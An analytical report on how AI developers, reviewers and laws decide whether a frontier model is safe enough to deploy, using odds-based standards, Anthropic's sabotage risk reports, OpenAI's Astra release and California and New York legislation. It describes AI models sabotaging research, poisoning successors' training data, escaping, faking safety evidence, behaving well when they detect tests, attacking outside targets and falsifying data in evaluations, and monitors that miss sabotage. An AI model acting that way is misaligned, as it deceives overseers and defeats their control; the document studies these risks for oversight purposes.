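The narrower use passes because the limits remove 72% of the harm but only 40% of the benefit. If they removed the same share of each, the ratio would still be 19:1. A company should therefore start by restricting the permissions that are dangerous but seldom useful. Cutting the number of users in half may achieve little if the remaining half includes everyone who trains the next model.

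The other option is a pilot in which a few teams use the model for six weeks and staff review everything it does. The pilot is itself an internal deployment, so it has to meet its own standard. If its ratio is also 9:1, the board can approve it at odds of 14:1. Suppose a safe model would complete the pilot without a serious incident 92% of the time and an unsafe one 23% of the time. A clean result has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the odds to 56:1, a probability of 0.982. The company can then use the model more widely. A serious incident would lower the probability to about 0.59, too low even for the narrow use.

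A pilot provides much weaker evidence if an unsafe model can tell it is being tested. If 77% of unsafe models would behave well for six weeks and wait for more access, a clean result would raise the odds only to about 17:1, still short of 19:1. The pilot also has to include the kinds of work the model will do later, because six weeks of fixing websites would show little about how it would handle the training data for its successor.

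### Anthropic's reports on sabotage

Anthropic has published more of its reasoning about internal use than most developers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models the company had deployed by the summer of 2025, as practice for future obligations. Anthropic then published the report on Claude Opus 4.6, followed by two Risk Reports covering all its models, including those used only internally. METR reviewed the sabotage or misalignment argument in each of these reports.

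| Report | Main models | Stated risk | METR's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible | Same day |
| Sabotage report and Risk Report, February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | March 2026 (sabotage report) |
| Risk Report, August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | Low | October 2026 |

The February Risk Report argues that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to sabotage Anthropic's work in a way that led to catastrophe. It considers eight routes, such as doing deliberately poor safety research, hiding weaknesses in code for a later model to exploit, poisoning a successor's training data, and escaping to run independently. Its case that the model was not dangerous rests on four claims:

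- Experience with earlier models, and the way Anthropic trained this one, made dangerous goals unlikely from the start.
- An assessment of the model's behaviour found no such goals.
- The model was not capable of deceiving that assessment.
- It had little ability to reason in ways people could not read, or to complete long software tasks reliably.

The third claim supports the second, since a clean assessment means little if the model could have faked it. The third and fourth claims also rest partly on the model's inability, and such arguments get weaker as models improve. The report also cites monitoring and security controls, which might still stop the model if it did have harmful goals.

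By August, Anthropic had expanded the argument to eight claims and given many of them a likelihood. Anthropic thought it unlikely that its models had strong covert abilities, and very unlikely that they had severe, pervasive misalignment it didn't know about. If they did have such misalignment, it thought safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm. "Very unlikely" could mean, for example, 3%, and "somewhat likely" 60%. If every model with such misalignment would attempt a catastrophe, the chance that one tried and nothing stopped it would then be 0.03 × 0.40, or 1.2%. That is 12 times the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues gave as an example of an acceptable risk.

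The overall rating for misalignment rose from "very low" to "low", though Anthropic thought the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". Reporting the worse rating is reasonable when the evidence fits both, for the same reason that a threshold counts as crossed in a rule-out test when there is doubt about whether it has been.

These grades describe how large the risk is, not how sure Anthropic is of its estimate. The February summary separates the two for only one danger, new chemical and biological weapons, which it rates as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". A board would need both for every danger, because a rating of "very low" with 60% confidence could be a worse basis for approval than "low" with 99% confidence.

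Anthropic's final test in February was whether the benefits of its work outweighed the harm to society. It concluded that they did, partly because continuing kept the company in a position to do other beneficial things. This resembles the cost formula, but it counts a much broader benefit than the value of using one model. If a company counts its own survival as a benefit of every deployment, it can justify a much lower standard each time. The relevant benefit is what the company would lose by delaying or narrowing that use, and in most cases it would survive the loss.

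A report can also be wrong about whether the safeguards it relies on were working. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic revised one of its February verdicts after discovering that the filters had been off for these chats. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the gap lasted 11 months and led to a worse rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons. Good tests of the filters would not have helped, since the filters weren't running. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists another August disclosure, about unmonitored and unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. A safety case for internal use should therefore include regular checks that its safeguards are running everywhere the model is.

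### What outside reviewers disputed

METR broadly accepted Anthropic's low risk estimates but questioned parts of the reasoning. It saw an unredacted version of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report and other internal material. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, though some parts needed more analysis. Anthropic revised the report during the review, and METR also assessed the new version.

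METR had a more serious objection to the February argument about automated research. Anthropic had rated this risk very low, partly because Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate the work fully. METR replied in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that models could speed up research substantially before they could automate all of it, and that this could be dangerous too. Anthropic could therefore be right about what the model was able to do and still not have proved that the risk was very low, because its argument covered only one of the ways the danger could arise.

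METR also doubted Anthropic's survey evidence, because its own research had shown that well-calibrated answers to similar surveys are hard to get. Even employees who know a model well from daily use may misjudge how much faster it makes them. A better check would be to give some staff the model and others an older one, then compare how long they take to do the same work.

As ai.rud.is points out, by August Anthropic's models did so well on its best task-based tests for automated research that the tests were no longer informative. METR then got much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not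 discuss. Much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to weigh it.

The review of the misalignment argument was more limited. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Reviewers who see only the finished argument can find gaps in its logic but cannot find test results that the company left out.

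Reviewers have since gained more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's, and said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes similar arrangements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, including rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. These arrangements make it easier to discover what a company left out, but they don't settle whether a critical finding can stop a deployment.

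Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, thinks it is premature to talk about "verifying" safety claims. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) objects that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to confirm or disprove. Cotra wants investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions and judge whether the investigators did a good job. Publication would also let competitors copy safety methods that work.

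Cotra is right that an auditor can't do much with a claim like "the risk is low". But a board has to decide about this month's model before the science matures, and a structured argument at least shows where evidence is missing. The redactions are a harder problem, because some details could speed up a competitor. One compromise is to publish how much each hidden item changed the reviewers' estimate. Readers could then see whether the conclusion depended mostly on evidence they could not examine.

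METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that regular assessments of a whole company suit misalignment risk better than assessments at each release. METR had tried this approach in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Regular assessments cover models that a company never releases, but they lag behind new ones. The August Risk Report covered models up to July 15, and METR's reviews of it appeared 14 and 16 weeks after that date. METR's review of the February research argument did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. A company that relied only on such reviews could always be using a model that nobody outside the company had assessed, so it also needs a decision before each new high-risk use.

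### When AI systems produce the safety evidence

In its policy, Anthropic expects that models able to automate AI research may also do much of the work behind risk assessments. It says that analyses of threats from AI should then meet "very high evidentiary standards" and include careful consideration of whether AI systems have manipulated the key evidence. A model that writes the tests, runs them and summarises the results has many chances to hide a problem, and it would have a reason to do so if it aimed to protect itself or its successor.

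Suppose a board has three clean results, each with a likelihood ratio of 4 because safe models produce it 92% of the time and unsafe ones 23% of the time. If the results are independent, their combined ratio is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Now suppose that AI systems produced all three, and that an unsafe model would have a 10% chance of faking the whole set. Unsafe models would then produce three clean results about 11% of the time instead of about 1%, and the combined ratio would fall from 64 to about 7.

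More evidence of the same kind can't solve this. However many clean results the AI systems deliver, an unsafe model has at least a 10% chance of producing them all, so the combined ratio can never exceed 10. Starting from 14:1, the invented company could never get past 140:1, a probability of 0.993, which is below the 0.995 standard for general release.

"Very high evidentiary standards" could mean that the board must be more certain before it acts or that it must have better evidence. The possibility of manipulation is a reason to require better evidence, because it lowers the probability that the system is safe without changing the cost ratio. That ratio may also rise, because a model that can automate research can do more damage, but a board should account for that separately. If the board only required more certainty, it might accept more evidence from the same doubtful source.

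To get past the cap, the company needs evidence that the model could not have faked. Staff could repeat a random sample of the tests themselves, on computers the model can't reach. They could keep logs that no AI system can edit, and use an older, weaker model to check a newer one's work. They could also plant known problems in the material that an AI reviewer examines. If the reviewer reports all 40 planted problems, staff can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 7% of problems like those. But it might still report the planted problems and conceal problems that would expose its own goals.

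Anthropic's August report includes a review by Claude of the company's misalignment assessment of Claude models. Claude's agreement should count for very little, because a misaligned model would probably also agree with a reassuring assessment. An objection is more useful, since people can check whether it is correct without trusting the model that raised it. A company can safely use AI to look for flaws in a safety case if people verify any it reports and don't treat a failure to find any as evidence of safety.

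Anthropic also plans to keep logs of all its critical AI development and have AI systems search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. No human team could read that much. The safety case therefore depends partly on these AI systems, and the company has to show that a misaligned model could not mislead them or be one of them.

The policy requires stronger evidence once a model reaches the threshold for automating research, but the risk of manipulation grows with each part of the safety work that staff hand over to AI. Without waiting for a formal finding that a model has reached the threshold, a developer could record which parts of each safety case an AI system produced and get independent evidence for any part that approval depends on.

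## The standard for release to outside users

Inside the company, a developer knows who is using its model and can talk to them if something looks wrong. After release, most users are strangers, and a few want to do harm. Mistakes are also harder to undo, because withdrawing a model doesn't delete an attack plan that somebody has already saved.

To account for deliberate misuse, a test has to show how much time and skill a determined attacker would need to get past a safeguard, which matters more than the average failure rate. If a safeguard stops 99.9% of dangerous requests, employees might take years to stumble on one that gets through, but an attacker can keep trying and then reuse and share whatever works.

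### Forms of release, from most to least reversible

The illustrative standards for outside use rise as the developer gives up control.

| Form of release | What the developer can still do afterwards | Odds of safety required | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted users | Contact or cut off any user, and investigate what that user did | 49:1 | 0.98 |
| General access through the developer's servers | Improve safeguards, ban accounts or withdraw the model | 199:1 | 0.995 |
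| Downloadable weights | Warn people and help them defend themselves | 999:1 | 0.999 |

As with use inside the company, limiting access lowers the standard only if it removes a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. Suppose wrongly clearing a model for general release would do $19.9 billion of harm and wrongly holding it would cost $100 million, a ratio of 199:1. With access limited to vetted organisations, the figures might be $1.96 billion and $40 million, or 49:1. The limit removes about 90% of the harm but 60% of the benefit. This difference is plausible for a tool that finds security flaws, because a few thousand organisations maintain much of the world's important software. It is less plausible for a homework tutor, whose benefit depends on many people having it.

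How far a developer can reverse general access depends on the danger. OpenAI expects that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so banning the account partway through could still prevent the attack. But once a user has a working attack on a browser, a ban doesn't remove the danger, which lasts until the browser's makers fix the flaw and people install the update.

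Google warns that people who can download a model's weights may be able to remove any safeguards. The safety case for such a model therefore has to rest almost entirely on its inability to do serious harm, even after others have trained it further. OpenAI's framework accordingly calls for testers to fine-tune a model (train it further on chosen examples) if the company plans to publish the weights.

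Google allows two exceptions. It can skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the remaining risk would be acceptable even for a model that had reached a dangerous level. This is sound because Google assumes the untested model has reached that level. Google can also set aside its recommended security level if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. This test has the same form as the cost formula, but Google doesn't specify how sure it must be, even though publishing the weights is the one release it could never reverse.

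### What the developers' phrases leave open

The three companies' standards for release are short phrases, and each leaves out something that a board would need to know.

OpenAI won't deploy a highly capable model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets no maximum acceptable probability for such harm. Its Safety Advisory Group can recommend deployment once it is "confident" that the safeguards are sufficient, but OpenAI gives no figure for that confidence either. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. In the framework, OpenAI tells staff to choose a measure and a pass mark for each safeguard. A pass mark for a safeguard such as a filter is useful, but it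 doesn't measure the probability of a catastrophe.

Google applies the phrase "acceptable level" to the increase in the likelihood of harm that a release would cause. It acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis, and says that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk, "balancing safety with innovation". If the value of innovation helps to determine what is acceptable, a more useful model may be allowed to carry more risk. The cost formula has the same implication, but the decision-maker has to write down both costs to use it.

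Anthropic recommends a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm with weapons that people already know how to make. "Strong" describes the quality of the proof. It is unclear whether a rise in likelihood from 1% to 1.1% would be significant. Anthropic expects to keep meeting this recommendation itself but doesn't guarantee it, because attackers adapt. It also admits that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment.

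In each case, the company that wants to release the model decides whether the standard has been met. OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, with oversight from a board committee. Google leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function", which its framework doesn't name. At Anthropic, executives normally approve the risk reports, and since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review and approve the choice of reviewers.

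One criticism of phrases like these is that they fit any level of risk. One board could release a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, while another could accept no more than 1 in 10 million. Both could truthfully say that they had sufficiently minimised the risk, and no outsider could show that either had broken its own rule.

Developers reply that precise requirements go out of date. Anthropic says AI is changing too fast for it to specify in advance which tests or safeguards will be needed. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he was glad to unwind old requirements that seemed to be "distorting our safety efforts". How quickly tests stop being useful is good evidence for this reply. OpenAI retired one biology test partly because early versions of a model had inferred from a variable's name that each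 question had a single right answer.

The reply is convincing about tests and safeguards, but it gives no reason for the acceptable risk to be vague too. A limit such as "no more than a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people" doesn't become outdated when attackers find new methods. A developer could publish that limit and the confidence it requires without committing to particular tests or safeguards. If it thinks its estimates are too rough for that, it could at least describe some test results that would have made it refuse the release.

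### OpenAI's argument for releasing Astra

OpenAI found that Astra was at the Critical level in cybersecurity, so it couldn't argue that the model was too weak to do serious harm. The case for releasing it in September 2026 therefore depended on safeguards and on the model's own behaviour. It had to address both people using Astra for attacks and Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for. The scenarios OpenAI considered included a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the international financial system costing billions of dollars.

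OpenAI used several layers of safeguards against misuse. It trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests. In higher-risk uses, classifiers monitor the model's internal activity and can hold back an answer while a second system checks it. Other systems scan conversations, and OpenAI can restrict or ban accounts. The system card compares Astra with its predecessor on several tests of these safeguards.

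| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused cyber requests designed to defeat earlier models | 59% | 91.5% |
| Refused the most severe biology requests of the same kind | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Refused biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Allowed biology requests that SecureBio considered harmless | 99% | 95.3% |

The first two rows show the model's refusals without the other layers. If refusal were the only protection, someone making ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. The other layers therefore have to stop many of the attempts that the model doesn't refuse. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a version with safeguards in place and found that Astra also refused more harmless requests, nearly 5%, up from 1%.

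OpenAI searched for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse. Its testers could see Astra's private reasoning and the rules its safeguards apply, which outside attackers can't. One measured part of the search used about 200,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. Known attacks didn't produce working exploits on the benchmark, but OpenAI found new attacks that elicited some help with exploits, and it added protections against them. Four private companies also looked for jailbreaks and were told which layer had blocked each attempt. They found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak, which are based on how much forbidden help it unlocks and how much less capable it makes the model.

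OpenAI could test how informative this result is by leaving a known weakness in a test version and seeing how many of the four find it. OpenAI expects that some jailbreaks will exist for any such model. It aims to make them hard to find, but gives no figure for how hard is enough.

The evidence about Astra's own behaviour was more mixed. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking tests where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 1.3%. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and the Institute couldn't tell how much this affected Astra's actions.

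Apollo Research had three days to test Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at its highest effort setting, Astra mentioned being tested in about half of Apollo's samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions when customers let it use tools. The company warns that the monitor may miss things or act too late to prevent harm. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's written reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than its predecessor's did, and that Astra has more control over what it writes in that reasoning. OpenAI was still confident about the release, mainly because Astra respected restrictions better in tests.

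This is the weakest step in the argument. Good behaviour in tests is least reliable as evidence of safety when a model recognises tests and hides its intentions, and monitoring is supposed to catch that kind of model. The two protections could therefore fail together. In OpenAI's favour, most of the worrying monitoring results came from experiments in which staff told Astra to avoid detection. In one of these, a specialised monitor that saw both reasoning and actions caught nearly all the sabotage. The monitoring system OpenAI actually uses did less well, and didn't always rate the sabotage as urgent enough to page the security team.

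The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch. Both had an internal report with details that could help attackers, so outsiders can't see everything behind the decision. The public summary gives no overall estimate of the chance of severe harm. Publishing one wouldn't have helped an attacker, and it would have shown how OpenAI interprets "sufficiently".

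### Why the strongest cyber functions went to fewer people

Defenders often need to build a working attack to test whether a flaw is dangerous and whether their repair works, but a criminal could use the same attack. OpenAI therefore let a small group of testers use GPT-6 Astra for advanced cyber work first, and planned to extend this access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the model was limited at launch to defensive tasks such as secure code review.

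With the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit (a demonstration that a flaw is real). With Daybreak Blue access, it completed 92%. For authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Daybreak Blue still has restrictions, and with it Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests on a separate test of advanced cyber requests.

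OpenAI could apply a different standard to each part of the release by splitting it. Most people have no use for a browser exploit, so withholding it from the public prevents a lot of harm and blocks little legitimate work. Withholding it from the people who maintain the browser would block much more. Axios notes that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses, which may have to defend themselves against attackers using other AI models. Expanding the vetting programme as far as is safe would reduce that loss.

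A restricted release also needs a different kind of proof. OpenAI's framework describes "trust-based access" as a claim that the people who get the model won't use it in a way that poses a risk of severe harm. Tests of the model can't establish this, because it depends on those people and the security of their accounts. Suppose each approved organisation has a 1-in-1,000 chance of misusing its access or letting a criminal steal it. The chance of at least one failure is about 5% with 50 organisations and 63% with 1,000. Vetting that is good enough for a first group may therefore be too weak for the whole programme, which is a reason to expand in stages and keep checking existing members.

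### Using limited access as evidence

The hypothetical company finished its internal pilot with odds of 56:1 that its model was safe, based on watching employees use it. Outside users will bring tasks that the staff never thought of, and some may try to misuse the model, so the board halves the odds to 28:1, a probability of 0.966. Release even to trusted users requires 0.98, so the company can't release the model yet.

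It hires a red team, a group of people who attack the model and its safeguards. A safe system would have no serious failure 90% of the time and an unsafe one 45% of the time, so a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 2. The result is clean, so the odds return to 56:1, a probability of 0.982. That is enough for release to trusted users, but general release requires odds of 199:1.

To close the gap, the company needs further evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 3.6. A trial with trusted users could provide just enough evidence if a safe model had a 90% chance of completing it without a serious incident and an unsafe model had a 25% chance. But the board should check again whether the next group of users is different. If opening the model to the public would halve the odds a second time, the company would need a ratio of about 7.

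A trusted-user trial is good at revealing accidents. It can show whether the model damages files, whether alerts reach someone who can act on them, and how often the safeguards interrupt legitimate work. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and early users can show which blocks are unnecessary. Loosening those blocks could make the model more useful with little added risk.

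The trial is much worse at revealing misuse, because the company chose these users for their good intentions. If none of 300 trusted users misuses the model in three months, the company can be 95% confident only that the rate among such users is below about 1%. Among a million users, 1% would be 10,000 people, and the public may well contain a larger share of attackers. The company needs other evidence about misuse, such as further red-teaming or rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses.

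Before the trial, the company should decide what would count as a serious incident and how much of each kind of use it needs to see. Otherwise, three months without a serious incident might mean only that people used the model for easy work. Staff should also read a random sample of sessions, because a lack of reported incidents is weak evidence if nobody was looking for them.

### Reopening the case after release

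A safety case for release describes a particular model, its safeguards and its users, and all of these can change. OpenAI promises to review its safeguards if it finds "reasonable evidence" that they aren't working as expected. It also requires new reports when a change, such as a significant new feature, means the old ones no longer reasonably apply. Google may update a safety case after an incident and sends material changes to its governance body. It requires a full new assessment of a later version of a model only if that version has meaningful new abilities or materially better performance, and Google believes this could undermine the original reasons for accepting the risk.

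These rules don't settle who has to prove what. One reasonable division would require little evidence from the person who raises a problem and more from the developer, which has the logs.

| Finding | What the person raising it should show | What the developer should then show |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak that works on many tasks | Someone else can repeat it | The repair stops it and close variants |
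| A safeguard that wasn't running | It was off for some users | What those users did, and that it now runs everywhere |
| A new ability, perhaps from better tools | The model completes a task that the case assumed it couldn't | The safeguards are adequate for the new ability |
| A serious incident | A plausible link to the model | The risk is still below the limit |
| A new way of using the model | Only that the use is new | The old evidence covers it |

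The last row can matter even when the model hasn't changed. On September 29, OpenAI added a section to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. An agent that works continuously has more chances to make a mistake than one that answers a question and stops, so tests on short tasks may not be enough.

In the company's own review, the developer should keep the burden of persuasion, because it got permission to release the model by making a case that is now in doubt. A regulator seeking to force a withdrawal might bear the burden instead, depending on the law.

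The invented company released its model to trusted users at odds of 56:1 that it was safe, just above the required 49:1. Any finding more than about 1.14 times as likely from an unsafe model as from a safe one would put it below the standard. For example, if a user reported a problem that was twice as likely from an unsafe model, the odds would fall to 28:1.

The company may not need to withdraw the model at once. Customers have by now built it into their work, so a sudden withdrawal might cost twice as much as never having released it. If so, and if the harm from an unsafe model is unchanged, the cost ratio for withdrawal is 24.5:1 and the standard is 0.961. With odds of 28:1 that the model is safe, or a probability of 0.966, the company can keep serving existing users while it investigates, but it shouldn't admit new ones, for whom the 0.98 standard still applies. It should also turn off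 the affected function in the meantime if it can do so cheaply.

A company could abuse this reasoning by releasing a model early and then arguing that too many people depend on it to withdraw it. The board can guard against that by considering the likely harm from a later withdrawal when it decides on release, and by keeping an older model ready as a replacement. It should also write down which findings would lead to a restriction. OpenAI says it won't accept a further decline in its ability to monitor its models "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that they are aligned, but it hasn't said what the limit is, so nobody outside the company can tell when a model has reached it.

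## What laws require developers to show

Developers have set most of these standards themselves, though California nearly set them by law in 2024. Later laws require developers to explain how they handle catastrophic risk, but none specifies a maximum probability of catastrophe or how sure a developer must be that the risk is below it.

### How SB 1047 changed before the veto

Senate Bill 1047, by California State Senator Scott Wiener, would have covered only models trained with enormous computing power. The legislature rewrote the bill's central test several times in 2024, and each version would have required developers to prove something different.

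The April 8 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) let a developer make a "positive safety determination" before training. The developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, with a margin for safety and for later modifications. One such capability was making it much easier to cause $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. There was no model to test at that stage, but a developer could meet the standard by showing that the new model would be no more capable than one that plainly lacked such capabilities.

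The developer had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury. A good-faith mistake was not a violation if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the bill's other requirements.

A developer that failed the test could still train the model, but it first had to secure the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety protocol. It had to refrain from training only if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. Doubt about the model's abilities therefore led to more safeguards, much as it did when Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 protections.

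The California Legislature then renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) points out that the bill expressly said reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty", although critics claimed that developers would have to prove that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe. Neither wording specified a probability. If a developer was 90% sure that its model had no hazardous capability, a court might have decided that it failed the first standard, because a one-in-ten possibility remained, but met the second.

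In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) described a version of the bill without the exemption. Every covered developer would have needed a protocol that gave reasonable assurance that its models would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Because the claim was now about risk, a developer could rely on safeguards as well as on the model's inability to cause such harm. From 2028, it would also have had to persuade an accredited outside auditor to issue a certificate before it used or released a model. The final bill dropped the certificate and required yearly audits instead.

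The August amendments changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", meaning the care a reasonable person would have taken. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin explained on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors that models can behave unexpectedly and developers can't foresee every harm. The new wording is about the developer's conduct, so a company that ran every sensible test and was still only 60% sure its model was safe could have argued that it had taken reasonable care, though it would have struggled to give reasonable assurance.

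The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) also kept a ban that depended on the model itself, however careful the developer had been. A developer could not release a model, or use it for anything beyond training and evaluation, if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. American courts often judge reasonableness by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would be expected to prevent, which is close to the cost formula. If a month's delay would cost $30 million and remove a 1% chance of $10 billion in harm, the expected saving is $100 million, so going ahead without the delay would be unreasonable.

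To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could compare the developer's protocol with those of similar developers. This is easier than assessing care in the abstract, but it is a poor guide if the whole industry tests badly. The bill made the comparison "relevant but not conclusive".

The state would have had to prove a violation, and the amendments also restricted when it could collect penalties. For a first violation, the main civil penalty was up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and it applied only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Brookings calls this the most significant amendment and writes that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent practices before harm was imminent. The final text seems slightly broader than that, because the provision letting the attorney general seek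 a court order didn't mention harm. But Calvin notes that California courts grant such orders only when a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury.

Brookings expected the change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" in California's SB 1047 to reduce rigor in safety and increase legal certainty. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024.

### The laws in force or due

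Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). New York and the European Union have comparable rules.

| Law | When duties apply | What a large developer must show | Who receives it | Who must prove a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | At release, and regularly for internal use | How it manages catastrophic risk, and what its assessments found | The public and a state emergency office | The attorney general |
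| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same, plus a filing before it develops or operates a model | Much the same, plus its owners and contacts | The public and a state financial regulator | The attorney general, or the regulator for a missing filing |
| EU AI Act, for companies that follow its Code of Practice | During development and use, with a full assessment before sale | That the risks are acceptable | The Commission's AI Office | The Commission |

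### What SB 53 adds to disclosure

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a law in the AGORA database, requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework describing how they set capability thresholds, apply safeguards and manage internal use. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. The Act sets no maximum acceptable risk, so a company could publish an assessment that found a high risk and release the model the same day without breaking this law, unless its own framework ruled that out.

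SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes. This makes the company's promises legally binding, which also gives it a reason to promise less. If a framework forbids release when the yearly chance of catastrophe is above 1 in 10,000, an internal estimate of 1 in 1,000 for a released model would be strong evidence of a breach. If the framework only requires the company to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, as OpenAI's does, a breach is much harder for the attorney general to prove. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, though the Act does not require the justification to be sound.

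The Act prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so a sincere claim that a risk is "very low" might still be illegal if the company had no sensible basis for it. The Act does not specify who must prove good faith. Justice O'Connor noted in *Schaffer v. Weast* that courts may give that burden to a defendant who claims an exemption.

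SB 53 also limits arguments from marginal risk. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that people can get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). A company can therefore point to a textbook that contains the same instructions, but not to a rival's chatbot.

A large developer that uses its models internally must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from that use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The office keeps the summaries confidential and has no power under the Act to stop the use. The duty to report incidents is also narrow. If a model escapes its developer's control without injuring anyone or causing a catastrophe, the developer must report it only if the model deceived the developer to get around its controls,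 and did so in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. An escape through an ordinary security hole might not have to be reported.

SB 53's clearest rule on the burden of proof protects employees who work on safety risks and report a danger or a violation. An employee who sues for retaliation must first show, by a preponderance of the evidence, that the report contributed to the company's action. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons even without the report. The law places no comparable burden on developers to justify releasing a model.

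The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists several late changes that weakened the bill, including the good-faith exception and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. For any company large enough to be subject to it, a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. SB 1047's main penalty could have reached at least $10 million for a first violation, because it covered newly trained models only if their computing power cost more than $100 million.

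### What New York removed

New York briefly had a law that set a standard for release. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. That version barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required a yearly independent audit. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, reports that the amended version of March 2026 dropped both provisions and copied much of SB 53. The amended version also dropped the original's protections for whistleblowers, so New York's Act has no counterpart to California's burden on employers.

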